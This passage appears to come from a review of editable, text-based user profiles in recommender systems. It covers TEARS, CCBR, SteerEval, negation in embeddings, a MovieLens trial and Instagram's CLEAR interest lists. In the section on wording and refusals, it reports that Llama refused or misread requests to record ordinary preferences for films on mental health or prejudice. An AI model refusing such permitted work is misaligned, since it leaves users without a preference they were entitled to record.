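A decoder turns z into a score for every item. The system recommends from the summary alone when α = 1 and does not use the summary when α = 0.

Mixing two embeddings makes sense only if each position means the same thing in both. TEARS represents each embedding as a bell curve in every position, with a mean μ and a spread σ, and its training penalises the distance between the two sets of curves:

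Σ(μ_text − μ_history)² + Σ(σ_text − σ_history)²

This is the optimal transport cost of turning one set of curves into the other. (LACE used optimal transport for a different job, dividing sentences among concepts.)

The table gives the NDCG of the top 20 for a version of TEARS built on RecVAE, a collaborative filtering network.

| Input | MovieLens | Netflix | Goodbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 26.4 | 54.0 | 17.6 |
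| Summary only, never aligned with a history | 24.9 | 47.9 | 15.1 |
| Summary only, after alignment | 27.2 | 50.9 | 16.0 |
| Best mixture of summary and history | 28.2 | 54.4 | 17.9 |
| Best mixture of genre counts and history | 26.6 | 54.2 | 17.6 |

Recommending from the summary alone was less accurate than recommending from the history on Netflix and Goodbooks, but a mixture of the two did slightly better than the history alone on all three datasets. The last row replaces the summary with a count of the items the person liked in each genre. On Netflix this did almost as well as the best mixture with text, so the prose there seems to have added little beyond a list of genres.

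### What the weight trades

To simulate a large edit, the researchers had a language model find a user's favourite and least favourite genres in the summary and rewrite it with the two swapped. In one summary, a user who enjoyed drama and disliked horror became a horror fan who avoided drama. The researchers then scored each genre's presence in the top 20 recommendations from 0 to 100, giving more credit for higher positions. The table shows how many points the new favourite gained and the old favourite lost.

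| | Most accurate α | New favourite, α = 1 | New favourite, α = 0.5 | Old favourite, α = 1 | Old favourite, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.54 | +61.4 | +22.2 | −45.0 | −23.1 |
| Netflix | 0.32 | +23.2 | +8.6 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Goodbooks | 0.22 | +27.5 | +11.9 | −23.9 | −12.1 |

Giving the text half the weight cut the gain by about 60 per cent and the loss by about half. A designer who chose the weight only for accuracy would often give the text even less. In the earlier film site example, the text and the history each gave a new war film a score of 0.4 until the student deleted her sentence. If the text had the Goodbooks weight of 0.22, the film would still score 0.78 × 0.4 = 0.31 after the deletion, and she would hardly notice the effect of her edit.

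The conflict is probably greater for people with long histories. When the researchers raised the number of films behind each profile from 10 to 100, recommendations based on the history improved, but those based on a summary alone got worse, perhaps because the summaries became vaguer.

Penaloza's group suggests that users could set α themselves. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) has a similar control for a different kind of recommender. It estimates how well each item fits a written request, such as "Never recommend me war movies", multiplies the estimate by an adjustable weight and adds the result to the usual prediction of engagement. If the weight is low, this request will only make war movies appear slightly less often.

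A larger response to an edit isn't always better. In the version of TEARS that used genre counts, the researchers gave one genre all the weight. That genre's score on MovieLens rose by 88.5 points, more than with any summary, but the resulting lists contained little else. If a test measures only the target of an edit, a system that ignores the user's other preferences will score highest.

### Small edits and short requests

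Most users will probably change a sentence rather than reverse their tastes. TEARS tests this smaller edit with a film that a user has rated but that the system ranks between 100th and 500th. A language model describes the film's themes in five words and replaces a sentence in the user's summary with them. When one user's summary gained the words "Self-worth, community, sacrifice, redemption, family", *It's a Wonderful Life* rose from 259th to 235th.

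With text alone, films typically rose by tens of places. This shows that the ranker responds to themes as well as genres, although a film ranked 235th would also be too low for anyone to see. In one version tested on Goodbooks, however, the target books fell by 33 places on average, and the average became positive only after the researchers excluded the worst 7.5 per cent of cases. A book that starts at 150th can fall much further than it can rise, so a few bad cases have a large effect on the average.

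Each of these edits also deleted text from the profile. To promote *Jerry Maguire*, the language model replaced a sentence about the user's taste for dramas that had elements of science fiction and adventure. *Jerry Maguire* rose 28 places, but the researchers did not report what happened to the films that the old sentence described.

The last test replaced the summary with a short request, such as "More horror movies", and gave it the same weight as the history. This moved the genre up the recommendations, as intended. But "Less horror movies" tended to move it up too, because any mention of a genre brought up its films. Subtracting the request's embedding from the history's embedding, instead of adding it, moved the genre down. To do this, the system has to know which requests are negative, and the paper suggests using a separate classifier to identify them.

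### Leaving the other preferences alone

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026), or CCBR, adds an editable summary to a site's existing recommender. It describes each item from its content, using photographs of clothes, film trailers or song recordings, and a language model combines the descriptions of a person's past choices into a summary. CCBR trains a text encoder to turn this summary into roughly the embedding that the existing recommender would give that person. A lightly retrained copy of the recommender's decoder then ranks the items.

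The researchers attached CCBR to seven recommenders. With one of them, EASE, NDCG@100 fell from 49.1 to 46.3 for films and from 45.2 to 32.7 for music, where the catalogue was much larger. A newer text encoder raised the music score to 37.8.

For the edit tests, a language model removed one attribute at a time from each summary, or added one that was missing, and the researchers measured the change in the share of the top 20 items with that attribute. If 6 of the student's 20 films are war films before she removes the genre and 2 are afterwards, the change is 2/20 − 6/20 = −0.2. For films, CCBR's changes went in the intended direction and were larger than those of TEARS built on the same recommenders. However, CCBR ranks from the text, while TEARS gave the text a weight of 0.5 in the accuracy comparison. If TEARS used the same weight in the edit tests, that would explain part of its weaker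 response.

Edits worked less well for very common and very rare attributes. About half of the films were tagged "drama", often alongside other genres, so drama was hard to add or remove. Edits about rare products such as slippers hardly changed the recommendations for clothes.

The paper also reports that two language models compared the clothing summaries before and after each edit and judged that at least 98 per cent of the edits had preserved all other preferences. This shows that the language model edited the text carefully, which matters for a fair test. But the check didn't cover the recommendations, and the ranker could still respond to a careful edit by rearranging unrelated items.

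Deleting a preference and stating a dislike turned out to be different operations. When the researchers changed "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror", the standard version of CCBR did not consistently recommend fewer horror films. Like UPR, it had learned almost entirely from what people liked. A second version, trained on summaries that also covered films people had rated badly, did recommend fewer.

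### Scoring a ranking by pairs

Zhou and colleagues designed SteerEval to test a wider range of requests than genres, and to test requests for less of something as thoroughly as requests for more. Its measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, for a tag such as "war". Take every possible pair of one film with the tag and one without it. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the film with the tag ranks higher:

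AUC = (pairs with the tagged film on top) / (tagged films × untagged films)

It is 1 if all the tagged films come first, 0 if they all come last, and about 0.5 if the order is random. Suppose the student's list has two war films, a comedy and a costume drama, which makes four pairs. She asks for fewer war films, and the list changes like this:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Pairs with the war film on top | AUC |
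|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | War film A | Comedy | War film B | Costume drama | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| After | Comedy | War film A | Costume drama | War film B | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

Before the edit, the war film ranks higher in every pair except the comedy and war film B, so the AUC is 0.75. After the edit, the war film ranks higher only in the pair of war film A and the costume drama, so the AUC is 0.25. The change is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which is negative, as she wanted.

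SteerEval ranks 50 films with the tag and 50 without, so there are 2,500 pairs of one tagged and one untagged film. A change of 0.02 means the tagged films moved one place on average. The measure counts a move from 90th to 89th as much as a move from second to first, so it doesn't directly show what a user would notice on the first screen.

### Ninety-four topics

The tags are 19 film genres and 75 content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where people vote on whether a film contains things that viewers may want to avoid. A film counts as having a warning if over 75 per cent of the votes are yes. For each tag, Zhou and colleagues used the same ten MovieLens users, which gave 940 cases of asking for more of a tag and 940 of asking for less. They chose the 100 films in each case to be similarly popular.

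Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion-parameter version, wrote a one-paragraph profile of each user from 50 ratings. The edit added a sentence to the profile, such as one saying that the user does not want to see mystery films. The researchers then ranked the films in two ways. In the first, Llama predicted a rating for each film from the profile and the film's title and description. In the second, mxbai-embed-large-v1 turned the profile and the film descriptions into embeddings, and the system ranked films by their similarity to the profile.

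| Ranking method | Change in AUC, asked for more | Change in AUC, asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model predicts ratings | +0.0476 | −0.0266 |
| Embedding similarity | +0.0636 | +0.0473 |

On average, the language model moved films in the right direction for 89 of the 94 tags when the edit asked for more, and for 76 when it asked for less. The movements were small, at 2.4 places up and 1.3 places down in a list of 100. Zhou and colleagues report extremely small p-values, but they treat all 940 cases as independent even though the same ten people recur throughout, so the real uncertainty is larger.

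Embedding similarity was better at giving people more of a topic, but when they asked for less, it moved the tagged films up by 2.4 places, about three-quarters as far as when they asked for more.

### Why "no war films" can bring more war films

Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, favourable or not, brings the profile closer to films on that topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, had already found this behaviour in the model Zhou and colleagues used. The model gave the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.93 to its negation, but only 0.89 to a paraphrase. Across the models in Cao's study, a sentence was almost always closer to its negation than to a sentence on a different subject. Cao attributes this to the models giving more weight to topic and grammar than to negation. That is reasonable for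 a search engine, since an article denying that polar bear DNA helps is still relevant to a search about polar bear DNA.

The student's three kinds of film show how this affects a ranking. Suppose an embedding records only how much a text is about comedy, war and costume drama, and ignores the word "not". A profile that mentions comedies at length and war films briefly is (1, 0.5, 0), whether the brief mention is praise or a complaint. The cosine similarities are:

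| Profile | Comedy | War film | Costume drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes comedies and war films | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Likes comedies | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes comedies, does not want war films | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |

If she replaces her praise of war films with a complaint, nothing changes, but if her profile had never mentioned them, adding the complaint would move them above the costume dramas.

Adding a fourth number to record the word "not" wouldn't solve the problem. Film descriptions would have roughly zero in that position, so the similarity to every film would fall in the same proportion and the ranking would barely change. The ranking changes as she intends only if the complaint makes the number for war smaller or negative.

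The same thing happens in search, and with newer models. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, tested 3,452 queries that asked for one thing and excluded another, such as the location of one airport without any mention of a second. With four embedding models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family, the excluded document appeared in the top five for 73 to 89 per cent of the queries. Their remedy, much like the one in TEARS, is to have a language model pick out the excluded topic and then subtract each document's similarity to it:

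new score = similarity to the query − β × similarity to the excluded topic

With β = 0.5, the student's war film would drop from 0.45 to 0.45 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.05, just below the costume drama. In the search tests, a β of 0.3 cut the rate for one OpenAI model from 89 to 54 per cent and hardly affected how often it found the right document. A β of 1 nearly eliminated the excluded documents, but the share of results containing the right document fell from 94 to about 80 per cent, because some right documents mentioned the excluded topic in passing. A comedy set in wartime could disappear from the student's list for the same reason.

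Spotify's written taste profiles also have trouble with negation, which Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026) name as an important limitation in *Textual User Taste*. They report that Spotify generates the profiles for millions of listeners and lets people add notes such as "more jazz". In a controlled test, the researchers added requests to the profiles and recomputed the embeddings. Requests for more of something did steer the recommendations as intended.

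A language model can do better because it reads the profile and the film description together. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested search systems on pairs of documents that differed only in a negation. Many did no better than random guessing. Language models that read and reordered the whole list did best of the systems tested, but worse than people. This kind of ranking is also slow, which helps explain why sites with large catalogues rely on embeddings. Ten SteerEval cases took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

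### What the ranker knows about the films

Results for genres and content warnings differ greatly, which the averages don't show. To separate a lack of information from a failure to follow instructions, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with a line added to each film's description saying whether the tag applied. They call this the oracle condition.

| Tags | More | Less | More, with oracle | Less, with oracle |
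|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 genres | +0.1095 | −0.0654 | +0.1660 | −0.1504 |
| 75 content warnings | +0.0320 | −0.0168 | +0.1211 | −0.1721 |

Without the extra line, a request to avoid something on the warning list moved the affected films down by less than one place. With it, they moved down by almost nine places, further than the films in a genre did. Llama could evidently follow the instruction, but it often lacked the information to identify the films it applied to. A short plot description is unlikely to reveal whether a dog dies, and for that warning the change was a negligible −0.0011. A larger model might have more information about the films, but SteerEval did not test one.

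Missing information can't be the whole explanation. If the AUC starts near 0.5, as it would for a random ranking, a ranker that fully followed a request for less would lower it by about 0.5. Even with the answers written into the descriptions, the AUC fell by only about a third of that. The rest of the profile still affected the ranking, as did anything else the model used to predict ratings. A partial reduction may suit someone slightly tired of a genre, but not someone who needs to avoid films about suicide.

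The oracle result also weakens the case for prose when a site has a reliable label for every film, because an ordinary filter can then remove the unwanted ones entirely. A written profile is most useful for requests that no label covers, but the ranker is also most likely to lack information about those requests.

Results also varied by genre. War was the easiest genre to increase, at +0.1452, but one of the three hardest to decrease, at −0.0230. The student's complaint would have lowered her war films by about one place. The figures for single genres are rough because each tag had only ten users.

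### Wording, rewriting and refusals

The result also depended on how the edit entered the profile, when Llama did the ranking:

| Kind of edit | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Add a standard sentence | +0.0476 | −0.0266 |
| Add a sentence written by a language model | +0.0417 | −0.0198 |
| Have a language model rewrite the whole profile | +0.0589 | −0.0379 |

Rewriting probably works best because it removes statements that contradict the request. A profile that praises "gripping stories of soldiers under fire" and ends by rejecting war films gives the ranker two conflicting instructions. Adding a sentence takes a few seconds, while rewriting requires the user to reread the whole profile, or trust a language model to do it and then check the result.

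Stronger wording had a stronger effect, especially in requests for less. Someone who asks for "no" films of some kind presumably expects to see none, but even these requests changed the AUC by only −0.0330, or under two places.

When the researchers asked Llama to write an edit, it sometimes refused or misunderstood, most often when the edit would say that a user wanted more films containing prejudice, graphic images or certain mental health topics. One of the researchers read Llama's output and excluded 53 warnings for which more than a quarter of the responses in either direction had gone wrong. Including them barely changes the average results for the standard sentence, which is written without a language model. But a user who wants serious dramas about mental illness might find that the editing tool won't record the preference, although the ranker could have used it.

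### What happened to the rest of the list

SteerEval checks the ranking itself for side effects, unlike CCBR. Each case has 100 films, including the one the user watched next. SteerEval measures that film's position among the 50 films in its group, either those with the tag or those without it. A request for more war films should raise all the war films together, so if the user watched a war film next, it should keep its place among them.

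| Request | Next film has the tag | Position before, out of 50 | Change after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Yes | 21.09 | +3.38 |
| More | No | 19.37 | −0.98 |
| Less | Yes | 20.47 | −0.58 |
| Less | No | 19.15 | +0.05 |

A positive change means that the film moved down. Zhou and colleagues consider the changes small and conclude that the rankings largely keep the user's earlier preferences. This seems right for three of the four rows, but less so for the first. Random order would put the film at about 25.5, so the original profile had placed it only 4.4 places better than chance, and the edit removed 3.4 of those places. After the student asked for more war films, the system would have been little better than chance at predicting which ones she would like.

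One possible cause is that the added sentence gives every war film a high predicted rating, and the system orders films with equal ratings at random. Each row covers 100 cases, so some of the change may also be chance. If the change is real, it may be better to use the old profile to order films within a genre and the request only to decide how many of them to show.

### The limits of simulated edits

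SteerEval's requests each ask for one thing, in nearly the same words as the tags that determine the score. Real requests may be harder to score. Zhou and colleagues mention "more intellectually stimulating recommendations" and a request not to encourage the user to watch more than two films a week. No database lists the films that satisfy the first, and the second is about how many films the user watches rather than which ones.

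Language models wrote both the original summaries and the edits in TEARS and CCBR, so the edited text resembles what the ranker saw in training. When a different language model wrote the summaries, TEARS's NDCG on MovieLens fell only from 28.2 to 27.1, but a user's own hurried phrases could differ much more from the training text. TEARS leaves an interface and user tests for later work, whereas Meta has studied edits by real users in a live feed.

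Because its users are simulated, SteerEval also can't measure whether a real person would be happy with the new recommendations. If the student asks for fewer war films and gets more costume dramas, SteerEval counts that as a success, even if she dislikes costume dramas. It ranks the films only once, immediately after the edit, so it can't show whether the change would last if she watched another war film the following week.

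## Editable interest summaries in MovieLens: what people did with them

Sun and colleagues at the University of Minnesota gave current MovieLens members summaries of their own tastes and let them rewrite the text as they liked. SteerEval, by contrast, took its users from old MovieLens ratings and most of its edits from a template. The Minnesota trial ran for eight weeks, from 29 March to 24 May 2025. In that time 5,804 people visited the site, and 1,775 of them qualified for the trial because they had logged in more than 12 times and rated more than 20 films in 2024.

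In the autumn before the trial, 266 members completed a survey about the site's existing profile page. They found the page helpful for understanding their tastes but less helpful for understanding why the site recommended particular films. Many wanted a short AI-written description of their preferences and an explanation of how those preferences affected their recommendations, but the trial included only the description.

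### From ratings to sentences

The new page had three boxes of editable text, covering recent interests, long-term interests and dislikes. Software wrote the text from the user's ratings:

1. It treats the top quarter of the user's ratings as films they liked and the bottom quarter as films they disliked. The top quarter of the past year's ratings represents recent interests.
2. For the two long-term boxes, it collects the top ten tags that members have attached to each film and sorts them into as many as five groups.
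3. It removes a disliked group if its embedding is too close to that of a liked group (a cosine similarity above 0.8), so that the profile doesn't contradict itself.
4. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, writes one sentence about each remaining group.
5. For the recent box, the same model writes a paragraph about the user's top genres, actors, directors, release years and languages.

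The quarters are relative, so even someone who rates only films they enjoyed has a bottom quarter. Sun and colleagues checked that most users had a clear gap between the two quarters, but a user whose top quarter starts at 4.5 stars and whose bottom quarter ends at 3.5 has such a gap and may not have disliked any of the films.

The grouping of tags also went wrong in places. One user's summary listed a dislike of films starring Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore, who share a first name but little else. Another summary turned the tags "great acting", "Michael Jackson" and "No John Williams music" into a dislike of films without strong musical scores. Three researchers compared 100 sets of summaries with the groups of tags behind them and judged 98 per cent of the summaries faithful. The sentence about the three Michaels could easily pass this check, because the mistake was already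 in the group of tags.

### What an edit changed

Editing a summary changed the displayed text and could influence later versions, but it did not affect the site's regular recommender. The paper doesn't mention telling users this, so some may have edited their summaries hoping to get better film recommendations.

The software rewrote a summary once the user had added ten ratings, or 10 per cent of their previous total. For the long-term boxes, it asked the language model to combine the user's edited text with a new summary based on the ratings. The prompt gave neither text priority. It described the new summary as the work of "a movie critic who knows about this user's interest".

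This design could easily bring back deleted sentences, because the language model can't detect that the user removed them on purpose. The student would do better to write that war films don't interest her, although the model would then have to reconcile two conflicting texts. Sun and colleagues don't report how often deleted sentences came back.

### Who edited

Of the 1,775 users, 216 (about 12 per cent) edited their summaries. Of these, 120 made one edit. The other 96 made about three each on average, and the most anyone made was 12.

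The paper has no count of how many people opened the page. It calls the other 1,559 users the "Reflected" group and describes them as people who read their summaries but didn't edit them. But people qualified through their activity on the site, whether or not they clicked the button that led to the page. Some may have closed the pop-up message about the new feature and never opened the page. The share of readers who edited could therefore be much higher than 12 per cent.

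Even 12 per cent is fairly high for optional work. In 2023 and 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 98.8 per cent of the 3.0 million prompts went unanswered. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one person could ignore hundreds of prompts, while anyone who made a single edit in eight weeks counted as an editor.

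### What they changed

Sun and colleagues sorted the edits by comparing the embeddings of the old and new text. They counted a sentence as retained if the similarity was over 95 per cent, reworded if it was between 60 and 95 per cent, and pruned if it was lower. Users who edited their summaries retained nearly two-thirds of the sentences about long-term likes but pruned over half of those about dislikes. They often reworded descriptions of recent interests instead of removing them.

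These categories measure how much the text changed, not how much the user disagreed with it. "Pruned" includes replacements as well as deletions. For example, one user replaced a sentence about disliking strong female characters with "Reality TV is garbage". The categories may also miss reversals. Embeddings often change little when a sentence is negated, so changing "disliked" to "liked" could count as rewording.

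Another user rewrote the whole paragraph about recent interests. The software had described a strong interest in comedy, drama and action films, and named several actors and directors. The user's version began, "I was recently watching movies with my girlfriend." The user added that the girlfriend doesn't enjoy certain kinds of film, such as those with deep plots or fantasy worlds, so the user had looked for easygoing comedies and mild science fiction.

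The software was right that this user had been watching comedies. The user's edit explains why, which ratings could not show, and implies that the interest may not outlast the circumstances. The situation is similar to the student's weekend with her little brother, except that this user could explain it in the profile. The next time the language model rewrote the profile, it would receive this explanation along with the latest genres and names, but it might not keep the part about the girlfriend.

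Rewording and pruning peaked in the second week and then gradually declined. Sun and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the summaries had come to match how users saw themselves. Edits would also have declined if the novelty wore off, or if users noticed that their recommendations hadn't changed. To separate these explanations, one would need to know how many people came back, read their summary and left it unchanged.

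### Why users and summaries disagreed

After the trial, Sun and colleagues invited all 216 editors to take a survey, and 26 completed it. The survey had no direct question about accuracy. The closest questions were ratings of each of the three boxes and of how useful the page was for understanding users' preferences. Respondents said the page helped only a little and did not obviously improve their understanding of the recommendations, though they were moderately satisfied overall. In their comments, many said the first summary had failed to reflect their tastes. One called the language model "a global averaging calculator". Because only editors received the survey, people who found nothing to correct had little chance to say so.

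Sun and colleagues conclude that a gap persists between the interests users see in themselves and those the system infers. Some of the gap comes from the system's errors. Users found unfamiliar directors in their summaries and complained of overly specific conclusions from sparse data. The music study by Sguerra and colleagues suggests that the writing also matters. Three language models wrote profiles of each participant from the same listening data, and participants' ratings differed significantly between models. One participant rated one profile 7 out of 7 and the other two 4, although all three were based on the same 15 tracks.

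A summary can also match someone's ratings but be wrong about the person, because the history is incomplete or misleading, as with the films people watched with others. One Deezer participant usually listened to a lot of reggae but found none in the profile. Another loved Carioca funk and Afrobeat but seldom played them because they didn't know how to find good tracks. More listening data would help with the reggae, but not with music the person rarely plays. Guo and colleagues reported that 41 per cent of the interests Instagram users rejected reflected content they had viewed without personal interest.

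The remaining possibility is that the summary describes the user more accurately than the user does. People may prefer a flattering picture of themselves, and few would want their profile to say they dislike strong female characters, even if their ratings supported it. The many cuts users made to the dislikes box fit this explanation. They fit system error just as well, because it is hard to tell from a low rating what the person disliked in the film.

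Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on how well MovieLens members know their own tastes. They found 551 cases in which a member predicted their rating for an unseen film and entered a real rating at least a day later. The predictions correlated at 0.69 with the real ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. The correlation was still 0.67 for films that members had rated years earlier and then reported as unseen. Those ratings came before the predictions, so unlike the later ratings, they could not have been influenced by a wish to be consistent.

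Members therefore know their own tastes, at least when asked about a particular film. But the recommenders matched or beat members on those old films, and the trained ones were about as good as members at ranking a member's own films. A rating is also partly a statement about oneself. A member who likes to be seen as an admirer of Bergman may predict five stars for *Persona* and then give it five.

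Most of the specific complaints in the MovieLens trial were about errors and misleading histories, so self-image is probably not the main cause of the gap. But nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. Asking users why they made each edit would be a simple way to start.

### When a wrong summary is useful

Sun and colleagues conclude from the gap that a summary doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, because a plausible mistake can get users to work out what is wrong with it and put their tastes into words. A follow-up, *Productively Wrong* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), argues that auditing an open profile makes film viewers more aware of their interests and more reflective about them.

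The trial offers two kinds of evidence for this. The first is a comparison of how four users described their tastes in surveys before and after the trial. One first said they went through phases of watching different genres. Afterwards, they mentioned well-acted mainstream comedy and suspense, and sometimes exploring the work of a particular foreign director. Another, by contrast, first gave a broad, reflective account and later named one film they hated and one they loved. Four people is a very small sample, and all of them were answering for the second time. Unlike the first survey, the second also suggested mentioning a film's cast, which alone could have made the answers more specific.

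The second kind of evidence comes from the site's logs. The table shows averages for the eight weeks.

| | No edits (1,559 users) | One edit (120) | Two or more edits (96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films viewed | 12.89 | 42.03 | 37.57 |
| Logins | 13.60 | 24.03 | 21.64 |
| Films rated | 10.53 | 17.13 | 15.33 |
| Films re-rated | 1.08 | 2.52 | 2.69 |
| Average rating | 2.95 | 3.40 | 2.97 |
| Similarity of films viewed | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

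Sun and colleagues treat re-rating as a sign of reflection, and editors re-rated more than twice as many films as other users. But the trial had no control group, and the editors were already re-rating more films before it began. The analysis adjusts for each person's activity in the previous eight weeks, but it can't adjust for whatever made some people edit their summaries that spring. A new enthusiasm for films, for example, might have led them both to edit their summaries and to revisit old ratings. Differences between the groups also explain only about 0.6 per cent of the variation in re-ratings, below the paper's 1 per cent minimum for a small effect.

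Two of the paper's other interpretations fit the results poorly. Compared with non-editors, people who edited once viewed less diverse films and people who edited repeatedly were no different, yet the paper's discussion says editing led to more diverse viewing. The paper also suggests that one effective correction may be best for satisfaction, because people who edited once gave higher ratings. No edit reached the recommender, so a correction could not have improved their recommendations.

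The logs also compare people who edited their summaries with everyone else, but the claim about reflection is partly about reading. The Deezer study has better evidence on this, because its participants only read and rated their profiles. One wrote that the exercise "made me reflect a lot" on how they valued the music they listened to. This is only one comment, but it suggests that a profile can affect someone who never edits it.

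### If the summary changes the reader

A re-rating may result from reflection, but it can have other causes. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people rate the same item differently on different occasions, and that they rate items closer to a predicted rating when they are shown one. Perhaps a sentence about someone's taste can similarly influence their ratings.

Suppose the student reads that she is strongly interested in Second World War films and decides this may be true. She gives the next one she rates four stars instead of three and a half, which moves it into the top quarter of her ratings for the year. The software writes her next summary from that quarter, so war films stay in her profile. She now agrees with the profile and has no reason to edit it.

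People stop editing a summary when it becomes more accurate, but also when they change to fit it. The decline in edits after the second week could reflect either of these, or a loss of interest. A mistake in a summary is useful if the user rejects it and explains why. If she accepts it, the mistake becomes harder to find because her later ratings support it.

This isn't necessarily bad for her, since she may come to enjoy war films. But her agreement would no longer be independent evidence that the software had inferred her taste correctly. An experiment could test for this by randomly assigning users to see no summary, an ordinary one, or one with a deliberate mistake, and comparing their later ratings of the films concerned.

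### Film enthusiasts and everyone else

The users in the trial made up only 31 per cent of the site's visitors over the eight weeks, and even an occasional visitor to MovieLens probably cares more about films than most people. Enthusiasts are more likely to notice that a director's name is wrong and to bother correcting it. They may also gain less from a summary. One survey participant thought it would be most useful for newcomers, since long-term film fans already know what they like. However, newcomers have given the software fewer ratings and may have less settled tastes, so they might be more likely to believe a mistake.

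In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group, thousands of American users of a large video platform, about short labels that a language model had written for their interests. Over 80 per cent said the label closely matched their viewing history, while 71 per cent strongly wanted more videos of that kind. The student could agree that "Second World War films" matches her history and still not want any more of them. The group still leaves out light users, because the system only writes labels for people who have watched enough videos.

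The labels probably got a better reception partly because they were easier to get right. They named topics a person had watched, whereas the MovieLens summaries also tried to infer dislikes from low ratings. A general audience would probably edit less than MovieLens enthusiasts did. But editing a MovieLens summary didn't change the user's recommendations, and more people might edit if it visibly did.

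## Editable interests in Instagram and Facebook

Editing the interest list in Instagram changes what the app recommends, whereas editing a MovieLens summary did not change recommendations. A page called Your Algorithm shows users the topics Meta's software has inferred they like. They can remove topics, add others and name topics they want less of. Instagram began testing the page for Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, according to Social Media Today. It launched the page in the US that December, according to AFP's *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). The page reached Explore in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Facebook's version followed in October 2026.

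Guo and colleagues at Meta describe CLEAR, the system behind these lists. In their example, a user adds "Painting" to the list and suppresses "Reality TV". The software processes the two edits differently, and the published evidence is much better for additions than for suppressions.

### How an interest gets onto the list

"Reality TV" appears because this user has watched some of it. CLEAR turns the viewing into a list entry in several stages:

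1. Software samples the user's recent activity, trying to cover many topics and not just the latest ones, and groups related events.
2. A language model reads the sample and proposes interests as short phrases.
3. The system looks for evidence of each phrase in the user's history and drops phrases with too little.
4. It removes near-duplicates and phrases that break Meta's policies.
5. It ranks the remaining interests and displays the top ones.

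The language model, which Meta trained for this task, has only 3 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues compared its proposals with lists that users had checked and completed themselves. On average, 81 per cent of the first ten interests it proposed matched the user's list, but they covered only 29 per cent of that list. Ten interests could not cover much more, because these averages imply that users had nearly 30 each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on the first ten and considerably better over the whole profile, but in a separate comparison it cost about 216 times as much to run.

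### Checking interests against behaviour

In the third stage, which Guo and colleagues call grounding, the system places the phrase "reality TV" in an embedding space where videos are close together if the same people engage with them. It then searches the user's history for nearby events. A second search compares the phrase with the videos' content, and the system combines the results of both searches.

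If it finds fewer than three supporting events, it drops the phrase. The events also show when two phrases are duplicates. "Dating shows" and "reality TV" are generally different interests, but they count as one for a user whose history supports both with the same videos.

Guo and colleagues chose the threshold of three by comparing the profiles with reference profiles that a language model had written:

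| Supporting events required | Retained interests that match the reference | Reference interests retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.9% | 46.2% |
| 1 | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 28.7% |

Going from one event to three made the profiles only slightly more accurate and removed almost a third of the reference interests they had contained. This may suit a displayed list, where a wrong entry is more noticeable than a missing one, but users can't correct an omission unless they think of the missing interest themselves.

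*GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), another project from Meta, proposes explicit rules for how much evidence an interest needs. An interest needs two deliberate positive actions, such as likes or saves, or three passive ones, such as watching for a long time. One deliberate action and two passive ones are also enough. Too many skips or dislikes cancel the interest. The researchers asked 11 language models to list people's interests and cite the evidence, had another model discard irrelevant citations, and counted what was left.

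Fostiropoulos and colleagues tested models on histories they had assembled by mixing those of similar users. The evidence supported 82 per cent of the categories that DeepSeek-R1, the most precise model, named, but it found only 44 per cent of the categories that at least one model could support. They conclude that the main problem is missing interests rather than invented ones. This seems too generous to the models, because in a separate test of eight of them on 593 real users, the evidence supported at most 57 per cent of any model's categories.

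Those 593 users had also reported their interests in a survey. Models that did well on the evidence test tended to match the survey answers better, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation is based on only eight models, so it isn't quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

The student's war films would pass both checks, since she watched four to the end and three would have been enough. Fostiropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that long viewing can result from distraction or auto-play, and that their test can't detect an interest that has since faded because it checks a person's history only once. Checking a phrase against behaviour can catch interests that the language model made up, but it can't show whether people care about what they watched.

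### What users rejected

Guo and colleagues had 393 users rate the accuracy of 7,261 interests displayed from their own lists, or about 18 each. The users rated about 88.5 per cent of the interests accurate. They also gave reasons for their rejections, and the last column below shows how often they gave each reason per 1,000 displayed interests.

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections | Per 1,000 displayed interests |
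|---|---|---|
| Viewed such content without personal interest | 41% | 47 |
| The interest was transient | 29% | 33 |
| No personal interest | 21% | 24 |
| Other | About 9% | 10 |

The largest group has the student's problem. In the first two groups, which make up 70 per cent of the rejections, the software had usually used real viewing but inferred the wrong interest from it, or kept a correct one after it was out of date. Requiring more evidence would not prevent many of these rejections.

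The 88.5 per cent figure covers only the interests that passed the evidence check and ranked high enough to be displayed. It doesn't measure how many interests were missing or how accurate the undisplayed ones were. The researchers don't explain how they chose the 393 users, and they pooled all the ratings, so users with longer lists counted for more.

### Why a removed interest stays removed

CLEAR stores the user's edits separately from the software's inferences, and an edit overrides any inference about the same interest until the user changes it. Suppose the user removes "Reality TV" but keeps watching it for a while:

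| Event | Inferred profile | Stored edit | What the recommender uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User watches reality TV | Interested | None | Interested |
| User removes the entry | Interested | Removed | Removed |
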